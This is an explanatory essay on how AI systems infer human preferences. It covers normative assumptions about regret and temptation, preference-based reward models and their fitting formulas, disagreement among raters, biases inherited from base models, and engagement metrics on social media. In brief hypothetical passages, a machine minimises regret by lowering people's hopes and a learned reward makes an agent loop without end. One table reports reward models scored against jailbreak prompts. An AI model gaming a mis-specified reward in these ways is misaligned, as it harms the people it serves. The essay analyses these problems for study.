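If nobody can inspect the modeller, an observer might rely on what people say about their choices. *Normative assumptions: regret* starts by assuming that people's feelings and expressions of regret reveal their true reward. Armstrong stresses that such an assumption is part of the definition of the reward, not a way of discovering one that is already fixed.

He tests the assumption on someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal probability, and then says "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". This person says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone. The reward function has four unknown numbers:

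- α is how much more the sword is worth to them than the iPhone.
- β is how much more it is worth to say "happy" than "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is added to β if the gift was the sword.
- δ is added to β if the gift was the iPhone.

At this stage, the observer treats the two remarks as mere actions, like pressing a button. Armstrong allows two planners, a rational one that always picks the best action and an anti-rational one that always picks the worst. The person's behaviour then implies:

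| Planner | "Happy" after the sword | "Unhappy" after the iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | β + γ ≥ 0 | β + δ ≤ 0 |
| Anti-rational | β + γ ≤ 0 | β + δ ≥ 0 |

The table gives no information about α, because chance picked the gift. But the person expressed regret about the iPhone, so under the regret assumption α can't be negative.

But both planners remain possible. Let α be 1 and β be 0. If γ is 1 and δ is −1, the person is rational, wants the sword and wants to be honest about it. If γ is −1 and δ is 1, the person is anti-rational, wants the sword and wants to lie about it. They tell the truth only because they always choose the wrong remark for their goal. We can therefore conclude from the assumption that the remarks are accurate, but not that the person meant them to be.

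A helper that only has to choose the gift could ignore this, since the sword is better either way. But a helper that assumed the person was anti-rational in general would wrongly conclude that, in all their other choices, they wanted the opposite of what they chose.

To rule this out, Armstrong lets the person influence which gift they get. Suppose they try to get the sword and then say they are happy with it. Someone who wanted the sword and was anti-rational about everything would have tried to avoid it. The only remaining alternative to full rationality is someone who is rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about discussing them. This mixed planner is more complex, so Occam's razor counts against it, especially if the person behaves consistently in many similar experiments. Occam's razor helps here, though it didn't for Nora, because regret fixes the sign of the reward, so the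 observer can't reverse the planner and the reward together.

The argument works only if expressions of regret are always accurate, and they aren't. People may hide their disappointment from a beloved but formal relative who gave them the gift, or they may be talking about a different gift. A reader of the post imagined someone who regrets every choice, so that their regret would reveal nothing about their preferences.

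One could say that regret is accurate in some contexts but not in others. Armstrong points out that Occam's razor then no longer settles what a person values. If someone warmly thanks an aunt for an iPhone, an observer can conclude that they like it or that this was one of the exceptions. The observer can't use simplicity to choose between the two without already having a description of the exceptions. That description would have to cover manners, family relationships, sarcasm and much else, so it would contain most of the knowledge about people that the simple assumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

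Armstrong suggests asking people which expressions of regret are likely to be genuine, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. Researchers would need some confirmed cases before they could look for such signs. He also warns that a machine with no other assumption might simply minimise regret, which it could do by lowering people's hopes instead of improving their lives.

### Answers, emotions and stories

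A broader assumption is that people are right about themselves in general, so an observer can just ask them. This rules out most of the strange rewards that fit Nora's behaviour, since she would deny wanting seawater. It also makes anchoring a bias if the students say they don't want their bids to depend on their social security numbers.

But people lie and deceive themselves. Engineers could train a machine to recognise lies, but somebody would have to label the examples, and those labels are also answers that could be false. If someone says they aren't racist and then says that statement was true, the second statement is no more reliable than the first. If other people label the examples, their opinions and biases shape how the machine judges the speaker's.

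Sincere answers can be unreliable as well. The students' bids were answers about themselves, and the students had good reason to bid honestly. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample. In such cases, asking people what they prefer may create the preference the observer wanted to learn.

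Emotions may also help distinguish a bias from a preference. Armstrong imagines a vendor who either insults or compliments a customer before naming a price. He would bet that customers pay more after a compliment. In another version, the vendor announces that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong considers it perfectly rational to pay less to someone who has insulted you in public, but is less sure about the private case. Anchoring experiments, by contrast, are calm, with nothing at stake except the product. If strong emotions are a sign of real preferences, the effect of the random number is a bias.

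This rule fails when someone manipulates people through their emotions. A vendor who flatters customers to overcharge them also arouses real feelings, and the rule would count the higher price as something the customers wanted. Impulsive clicking on social media raises a similar problem. The rule can also miss real preferences, because someone can prefer one brand of chocolate to another without any strong feeling.

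Armstrong's last candidate assumption is that the stories people tell about themselves help to define their values. He observes that these stories usually contain a few complex emotions and preferences rather than many simple ones. People therefore dismiss a small, isolated preference as a quirk or compulsion that they could lose without becoming a different person. A taste for prices near recently heard numbers would be such a quirk, so this assumption also makes anchoring a bias. But harmless peculiarities that someone enjoys and wants to keep would not count as values either. Armstrong admits that people's stories are vague and inconsistent, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

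He proposes combining these sources. Engineers would first choose the emotions and stories that matter and train a machine to recognise them. The machine would then learn from people's answers, interpreting them in those terms. Armstrong concedes that the machine would still be learning from human answers, since people label the emotions. He suspects that it would be less likely to invent bizarre categories, but he offers no test.

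The full list of assumptions is much longer. Gorman and Armstrong mention shared knowledge so obvious that nobody thinks to state it, for example that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. They also mention rules for settling conflicts within one person ("moral values matter more than tastes"), correcting preferences ("remove my unconscious prejudices"), and extending preferences to new situations. Programmers couldn't write down all of these assumptions. They would have to try some, see what the machine does, and adjust them. Until they finished, the machine would be acting on an incomplete set.

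### Building temptation into the planner

Engineers can also skip the general rules and model particular mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did so for false beliefs and temptation. Their program is given the path of someone walking through a small grid of streets to get lunch. The choices include a vegetarian café and two identical branches of a donut shop. The walker takes the shortest route to the café, passes one of the donut shops on the way and goes in. This is puzzling because someone who wanted donuts would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to the start, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking.

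Temptation can explain the route. In the program's model, a reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the walker is. This *hyperbolic* discount makes a reward especially attractive when it is very close. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 8 and a meal at the café is worth 15. From the start, the nearer donut shop is 5 steps away, the donut shop on the route is 6 steps away and the café is 7 steps away.

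| Position | Nearer donut shop | Donut shop on the route | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8/6 ≈ 1.3 | 8/7 ≈ 1.1 | 15/8 ≈ 1.9 |
| At the door of the donut shop on the route | Now out of the way | 8/1 = 8 | 15/2 = 7.5 |

A *naive* walker sets out for the café without expecting to change their mind at the donut shop's door, while a *sophisticated* walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. If the detour is 9 steps, the café is still worth 15/10 = 1.5 at the start, more than either donut shop.

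With these distances, the naive explanation works only if the café is worth between about 10.7 and 16. If it were worth less, the walker would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if it were worth more, they would have resisted. This narrow range makes temptation a less likely explanation than it first appears.

The program takes many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is given the walker's behaviour. Several explanations can therefore remain plausible. If the detour passes a closed noodle shop, the walker may have been avoiding donuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

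Evans and colleagues compared the program's explanations with those of human subjects in three experiments:

- They told 120 subjects that the walker knew the area, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The subjects rated four explanations, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation on the direct route and to avoiding it on the detour.
- Without this background, 31 subjects explained the direct route in their own words and 40 explained the detour. The program and the subjects agreed on the three leading explanations for each route. False beliefs and simple preferences came out ahead of temptation.
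- They showed 50 subjects three trips by the same walker, who chose donuts twice and reached the café once, by the detour. 54 percent thought that the walker preferred the café. The program gave this a probability of 59 percent.

An observer who ignored temptation would conclude from the three trips that the walker prefers donuts and that the trip to the café was a random error. The third experiment suggests that many people don't just count choices, but the similarity of the two percentages means little. If all 50 subjects had been 59 percent sure that the walker preferred the café and had given the likelier answer, all of them would have chosen the café. Only 27 did (54 percent), which is about what one would expect from tossing a coin. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 points, but the usual 95 percent margin for 50 independent answers is about 14.

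The program also contains a normative assumption, since it treats the values before discounting as the walker's reward and the discount as part of the planner. If the discount were part of the reward instead, the walker would want the café at the start and the donut at the door, and would act rationally both times. The route would be the same, but a helper that accepted this account would have no reason to steer the walker away from the donut shop.

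Evans and colleagues justify their choice on the grounds that it fits human judgement. They assume that people are expert at reading each other's preferences in familiar situations. They consider finding a different standard a priority for further work.

### What agreement shows

Armstrong takes people's agreement about anchoring as a sign that they use similar internal models of themselves and each other. If so, their agreement needn't reflect any fact about which reward is correct, because people who start from the same assumptions and see the same behaviour will reach the same conclusion.

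But part of what people agree on is factual, namely that the number was random and that it changed the bids. Most would probably also predict that a student who learned of the number's influence would want to change their bid, while someone who learned that nuts had influenced their offer would not care. Researchers could test that prediction. If it held, the two cases would really differ, which would also help explain why, as Armstrong notes, people's judgements of each other's rationality often seem to predict behaviour.

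Even a successful prediction wouldn't show that the original bid was a mistake. One observer might say that the revised bid reveals what the student wanted all along, and another that the experimenter talked the student out of a harmless habit. They could still agree about everything the student does and would do. Siding with the first observer requires the popular but normative assumption that a person's informed second thoughts have more authority than their first reaction.

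The example of the rude vendor supports the same conclusion. People may know all the same facts, including how the customer feels, and still disagree about whether it is irrational to pay less for his chocolates, because they disagree about whether rudeness should affect the price.

A reader of *Normative assumptions: regret* objected that Armstrong seems to assume there are no objective moral truths, although his argument is equally compatible with their existence. People might agree about anchoring because they all recognise such a truth, but they would agree just as readily if they had inherited the same assumption, so their agreement alone doesn't settle whether such a truth exists.

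An engineer may be able to rely on an assumption if people really do share it. Almost nobody would object to a machine that treats the effect of random numbers on prices as a bias. But in the case of the rude vendor, the engineer has to choose whose judgement to follow.

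## Preference labels: what a comparison means and whose it is

Companies that train chat assistants pay people to compare pairs of answers, then fit a reward model to their choices. The raters often disagree, so someone has to decide how much each rater's opinion counts. Even with a single rater, it isn't obvious what a person means by choosing one answer over another.

### From choices to scores

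Most reward models use the *Bradley-Terry* formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, a person picks A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the noisy-rational formula from Nora's case with two options and β at 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when A is 1 point ahead, and 95 percent when A is 3 points ahead.

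For each labelled pair, the reward model scores both answers, and the formula uses the scores to give the probability of the rater's actual choice. The *loss* is minus the logarithm of this probability. If the chosen answer scores 1 point below the rejected one, the probability is 27 percent and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Once the chosen answer is 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31.

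Over many labels, the average loss is lowest when the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the reward model should score A about 1 point above B. The engineers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

### Three readings of one choice

When an agent acts over many steps, people usually compare short clips of its behaviour. Engineers add up each clip's step scores and put the totals into the same formula. This assumes that people judge a clip by the reward the agent collects in it, which we call the *reward so far*.

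*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this seems wrong. One clip ends while a car is speeding towards a brick wall. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first car has collected more reward because it hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would probably prefer the second clip.

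Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its shortfall, which they call regret. For each step, they subtract the total reward the agent could still expect after its action from the value of the state it was in, then add up the differences. A clip in which every action was the best available has a shortfall of zero, however bad the starting situation was.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) suggest another reading, in which people judge each clip by the reward so far plus the reward they expect after it ends. That expectation is the rater's own and may be mistaken.

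A simplified version of their example shows how the readings differ. A robot stands in the second of seven cells in a row, with treasure in the seventh. The robot loses 1 point for each step and earns 10 for reaching the treasure. In clip A it takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right.

| What the rater judges | Clip A | Clip B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | −1 | −2 | A |
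| Shortfall (lower is better) | 2 | 0 | B |
| Reward so far plus expected reward | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |

Now suppose the rater wrongly believes the row wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left reappears at the treasure. They think the robot is one step from the treasure at the end of clip A, and expect 9 more points. To them, clip A is worth 8 and clip B is still worth 5, so they choose A. They would also choose A if they judged by shortfall, because they think going left is the quickest route.

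Suppose a machine has the information that the left end is a dead end. If it assumes that people have the same information and judge by shortfall, it will infer from this choice that there is something valuable at the left end. If it uses Marklund and Van Roy's reading, it fits two functions to the choices, one for the reward of each step and one for what the rater expects from the state where a clip ends. The second function captures the rater's mistaken belief, and the machine acts only on the first.

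It can separate the two because expected reward counts only at the end of a clip. If two clips end in the same cell, the expectations cancel, and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that unlimited comparisons reveal the person's goal in this way even if the person's beliefs are false. The proof assumes that some reward function represents what the person wants in the long run, and that they prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. It also assumes the person believes that nothing that happens in a clip permanently affects where the agent spends its time.

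In a simulation, two artificial raters had the same goal on a grid of 25 cells, but one believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and reappear on the other side. The raters chose differently, yet the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, a lot for such a small grid, to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range of the rewards. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same cell.

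Their reading is also the safest of the three to assume. If people judge by reward so far, the machine can still learn the right goal by setting all the expectations to zero. But if people take the future into account and the machine assumes they don't, it will generally learn the wrong goal. If people judge by shortfall, all three assumptions work when people's beliefs are correct, but they can all fail when those beliefs are wrong.

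### How people judge a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the first two readings in an experiment. They taught online subjects to drive a delivery van around a grid of 100 cells. Each move lost 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin earned 1 point, reaching the destination earned 50, and hitting a sheep lost 50. The subjects saw the points as dollars. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 subjects.

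Since they had taught the subjects the rewards, they could calculate how well each reading predicted the choices:

| Prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Reward so far | 0.62 |
| Shortfall | 0.57 |

A loss of 0.62 means that the formula typically gave a probability of about 54 percent to what people chose, and a loss of 0.57 means about 57 percent. Shortfall predicts better, but neither predicts individual choices well. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because subjects could say that two clips were equally good.

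There is more direct evidence that people look beyond the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in reward so far, subjects still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

The shortfall reading also needed fewer labels to produce good driving. With the larger sets of labels, both readings led to near-optimal driving, but the standard reading did so only because Knox and colleagues had added a second batch of comparisons designed to help it. Without that batch, a van trained using the standard reading drove worse than one that moved at random.

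The experiment can't tell us whether subjects were judging the driver's decisions or the van's prospects, because its task involved no luck. In such a task, the shortfall of a clip is the fall in total expected reward from its beginning to its end. When luck is involved, the two judgments can differ. Someone who judges decisions will think buying a lottery ticket was a mistake even if it wins, whereas someone who judges results will prefer the clip with the winning ticket. The shortfall reading also assumes that people can recognise the best action, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true where raters have little expertise.

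### When the fit returns something other than the reward

The standard fit may therefore estimate the wrong quantity. Marklund and colleagues worked out what it estimates if raters consider the future and each clip is one step long.

Suppose the robot is in cell 4 of the row, and a rater compares a step left to cell 3 with a step right to cell 5. Both steps lose 1 point, so the penalty doesn't affect the comparison. The robot can expect 6 more points from cell 3 onward and 8 more from cell 5 onward, so the rater picks the step right 88 percent of the time. The standard fit attributes the whole difference to reward and scores cell 5 two points above cell 3. But the two cells have the same reward and differ by 2 points only in value.

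Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If raters compare single steps from the same starting state, and these comparisons link all the states, the standard fit returns each state's value plus a constant instead of its reward. In their three-state example, this can leave the agent stuck in a state that is only a means to the goal. With longer clips, the fit returns a mixture of reward and value.

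Engineers have known for some time that learned rewards can include raters' expectations about what will happen later. Paul Christiano and colleagues, who popularised the standard fit in 2017, found this in their own experiments. In chess, a rater who only wants a win will often prefer a clip in which the program takes the queen, because that makes a win more likely. A program trained on such preferences could end up like the one Sutton and Barto describe, which captures pieces and still loses.

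If raters judge by shortfall, the mistake is less harmful. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that the standard fit then returns the *advantage* of each action, which is the negative of its shortfall. In the row of cells, a step right has an advantage of 0 and a step left an advantage of −2. A robot that maximises the sum of these numbers always goes right, as it should. The advantage is the original reward after potential shaping, with each state's value as its potential, so the best behaviour stays the same.

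This only works if the best action in every state scores exactly zero, and the labels may not ensure that. If raters compare clips of equal length, adding the same number to the score of every step changes both totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. Suppose the fit adds 1.5, so that a step right scores 1.5 and a step left −0.5. The robot then gains a point every time it steps right and back, and without discounting it will go back and forth forever instead of taking the treasure. If the added number is too low, an agent may end a task it should continue.

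Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small simulated environments with artificial raters. They compared an agent that added up the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers had correctly predicted the better agent from whether any closed loop had a positive total score. A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, where every further step is worth zero, which moves the best scores closer to zero but not all the way.

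The same ambiguity exists in chat assistants, though it usually has no effect on training. Engineers typically treat a whole answer as one step and train the assistant to produce the answer with the highest score, ignoring the rest of the conversation. If the score is a reward, ignoring the rest is hard to justify, because an answer can affect what the user asks next. If the score is an advantage, it already includes that effect, so picking the highest is correct. Knox and colleagues point out that the code is the same either way. The difference would matter if engineers added up the scores over a long conversation.

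This neatly explains why the standard method works so well, but only if raters can foresee how a conversation will go. A rater who sees one answer about a medical symptom may have little idea whether it will lead the user to see a doctor.

### Teaching raters to fit the formula

If people don't choose as the formula assumes, engineers can change the formula or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, took the second approach with the delivery van. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on a reward learned from people's judgements.) The researchers tried to move some subjects towards judging by reward so far and others towards judging by shortfall, and compared both groups with subjects they hadn't tried to influence.

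| What the researchers did | Subjects per group | Moved towards reward so far? | Moved towards shortfall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught subjects to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it on one task, then tested on another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

Displaying the number isn't possible in practice, since anyone who could calculate it would already know the reward. Changing the question doesn't require that knowledge. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge paths by reward so far, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage them to judge by shortfall, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

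Fatigue may explain the failure in the third row, because calculating a shortfall is hard work and those subjects reported more difficulty concentrating. They may also have had less room to change, since uninfluenced subjects already judged largely by shortfall.

In a version of the task with random teleportation, the researchers also tried the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider the van's prospects, but the only statistically significant change was towards judging by shortfall. The wording of a question can therefore affect the labels in ways the people who wrote it don't intend.

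The evidence from the smaller groups is weaker than it looks, because the statistical tests compare individual labels and each subject gave about 50, so a few unusual people could strongly affect the result. Labels that followed the formula more closely also didn't always lead to a better reward function. Subjects who learned to judge by the reward accumulated so far did judge that way, but the reward functions fitted to their labels performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from that kind of judgement.

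They stress that they want to change how people express their reward function, not the reward function itself. In the experiment they knew the reward function because they had taught it to the subjects. But when a rater compares two answers to someone whose father has just died, nobody knows the rater's reward function in advance, so it would be hard to check whether training had changed only how the rater expressed it.

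### Sixty raters against forty

The subjects in the van experiments had all learned the same rewards, but raters of chat assistants each have their own. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B. Sixty value A 1 point more than B, and the other forty value B 5 points more than A.

A wins 60 of the 100 choices, but the gains add up to 200 for B and only 60 for A. The standard fit uses only the choices, so it scores A about 0.4 points above B, and training an assistant on this score will push it towards A.

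The formula gives the same result for a single rater who can hardly decide between the two answers and picks A 60 percent of the time. An engineer who fits it to a divided group treats disagreement as indecision, and no amount of extra data would reveal the mistake. If B were worth only 1 point more to the forty, the total gains would favour A by 60 points to 40, yet everyone would make the same choices.

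Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, their mood or the instructions they received. They prove that when there is hidden context, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average worth to the raters.

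Their example is a company's assistant that helps American students apply to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If the company trains the assistant on its users' comparisons, the assistant will mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but a poorer student may never learn how to pay for university.

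Adding up the gains instead would require a common scale for different people's gains, and observing their choices doesn't provide one. If engineers asked people to rate how much they care, those who exaggerated would get more influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting each person equally and counting each unit of benefit equally are both normative assumptions, and engineers who use the standard fit adopt one of them without having to think about the choice.

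### What a third answer changes

The standard fit follows the majority when there are two answers, but a different voting rule when there are more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others.

Suppose the 100 raters also consider an answer C. The sixty rank the answers A, B, C and the forty rank them B, C, A.

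| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B and nobody likes C best. The fitted scores imply that about 58 percent of raters prefer B to A, when 60 percent prefer A to B. The fit places all three answers on a single scale, and B scores high because everyone prefers it to C.

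Here, adding C happens to lead to the answer with the larger total gain. If everyone had ranked C just below A, A would have averaged 80 percent and B only 40. The outcome depends partly on which alternatives the engineers include in the comparisons.

It also depends on whether raters are honest. Suppose the sixty realise that B is winning and claim to prefer C to B. B's average falls to 40 percent, C's rises to 50, and A wins with 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is well known to reward such misreporting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm they thought it should follow.

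Pooling isn't always a problem. If the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the standard fit usually ranks the answers by their average worth. This might be true of raters who differ only in how carefully they read, but the sixty and the forty disagree systematically about particular answers.

### What the instructions contribute

Hidden context can come from the instructions raters follow as well as from differences between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters were instructed to pick the more helpful and honest answer for half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer for the other half. The researchers trained a reward model on each half and another on both halves together.

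They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They also counted how often each model agreed with raters about which answer to an ordinary question was more helpful.

| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
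| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The labelling instructions make a large difference. A model trained only on harmlessness labels almost never scored the harmful answer higher, but its judgements of helpfulness were no better than chance. The model trained on both kinds of label fell in between, at a point nobody explicitly chose.

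Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of scores to each answer instead of a single one. A wide range shows that the labels conflict, even if nobody recorded which instructions the raters followed. Engineers can then judge each answer by the bottom of its range. With one version of this method, the harmful answer scored higher only 13.4 percent of the time, and agreement on helpfulness was 66.2 percent.

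These models and data are older, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current assistants. Judging answers by the bottom of the range is also a normative assumption. It seems sensible when helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, but in the grants case a few irritated users could cause useful information to be removed.

### What the base model contributes

Two companies that used the same raters and instructions could still end up with different rewards. To build a reward model, engineers start with a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text and adjust it to predict the labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated how much this starting point matters.

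One study examined ten leading reward models that anyone can download, each based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers had the models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study with the same method, Christian and others had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten models, the choice of base model accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in how much their word rankings differed.

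The 2026 study uses lists of words that psychologists sorted into *agency* (individual goals and achievement, such as "success") and *communion* (relationships, such as "friends"). Over 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, Llama-based models gave agency words a higher ranking for goodness than Gemma-based models did, and communion words a lower one. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they also favoured communion overall, but less strongly.

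The researchers traced the difference to the language models themselves. Before preference training, Llama already gave agency words relatively high probabilities as answers, and Gemma did the same for communion words.

They also used the mathematics of training to compare the two families directly. When engineers train a language model on a reward r, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result gives an answer y the probability

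P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) · exp(β · r(y))

where β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. If we know both sets of probabilities, we can work backwards to the reward. Christian and colleagues therefore asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. After giving less weight to words that neither model would ever say, they found that "Freedom" had the highest reward, and "Love" the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

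The difference inherited from the base model proved "surprisingly durable" across reward models trained on preference data from different sources and in different amounts. A limited set of labels leaves the scores of many possible answers undetermined, and the base model can influence those scores. An engineer who picks Llama because it is cheaper to run is therefore also choosing, probably without knowing it, a slightly different standard of what is good.

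It is less clear how much this matters to users. A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" as a one-word answer may have little effect on advice about a tax return. It could matter more when someone asks whether to take a job far from their family, but the one-word tests don't measure that.

### Writing the choice down

Developers can make some of these choices openly. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec, each describing how the models should behave and which aims should take priority when they conflict. People outside the companies can read these documents and object to particular rules, which they can't do when a priority is hidden in the mixture of labels.

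But somebody still has to apply the text to particular answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Buyl and colleagues, who found that raters have considerable discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that their judgements often differ. If a language model compares the answers instead, the result depends on how that model interprets the text, which may also be influenced by its pretraining.

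A written principle can't supply information that the labels lack, either. A company could state that a large benefit to a few people outweighs a small benefit to many. This would favour B in the case of the sixty and the forty, and information about grants in the case of the students. But the company would have chosen that principle over majority rule. To follow it, the company would also need to know how much each answer matters to each person, which a choice between two answers doesn't reveal.

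## Clicks and thumbs-up as a reward

Raters know that a company wants their judgement, but most of the reactions that companies collect come from people who are just using a product. These people click, linger, scroll on or press a thumbs-up button. Engineers like to use these reactions as a reward because they are free and plentiful. As with raters' labels, engineers have to assume what each reaction means. They also face a new difficulty, because a product that people use every day can change how they react.

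### Two reasons to keep scrolling

A click on a post is equally consistent with wanting to see it and with being unable to resist it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the user of a social media feed with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome the refill.

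Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. "System 2" thinks ahead. It decides whether to open the app, and whether to leave whenever system 1 isn't hooked. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average worth of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the worth of spending that time on something else.
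- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user would like to leave but can't until an item fails to hook system 1. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Therefore

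items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net worth of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net worth would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairly moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
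| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 9/10 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

An engineer who sees only the length of visits can't tell the second feed from the fourth. If the engineer keeps making the original feed more moreish, visits grow from 5 items to 10, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, visits are longest at the point where they are worth nothing to the user.

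Moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose the posts that hook system 1 are also more enjoyable, so v is 2 + p. When p is 0.5, a visit lasts 6 items and is worth 6.5, more than the original 5. The value of a visit peaks when p is about 0.55 and falls to zero when p is about 0.9, where visits last more than 14 items. Longer visits are therefore a good sign only up to a point, and the engineer can't see where that point is.

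The platform in this model aims only to improve its users' welfare, not to earn advertising revenue, so the harm comes entirely from the assumption that people want whatever they consume. But the model also makes a normative assumption by treating system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. Evans and colleagues made much the same assumption when they treated the walker's temptation by the donut shop as part of the planner. Someone who laughs at silly videos all evening and later calls the evening wasted might reasonably say that the laughter had some value.

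System 2 decides whether to open the app, so how often users return is better evidence of System 2's preferences than how long they stay. Some researchers have built recommenders on this idea. But return visits are still a coarse measure. The user of the fairly moreish feed keeps coming back because a visit worth 4 is better than none, even though the original feed was worth 5.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

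A more direct check is to ask people about the posts they see, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's ranking predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The newest tweets serve as a baseline because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry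 tweets under any ranking.

The table gives the main differences between the two sets of tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
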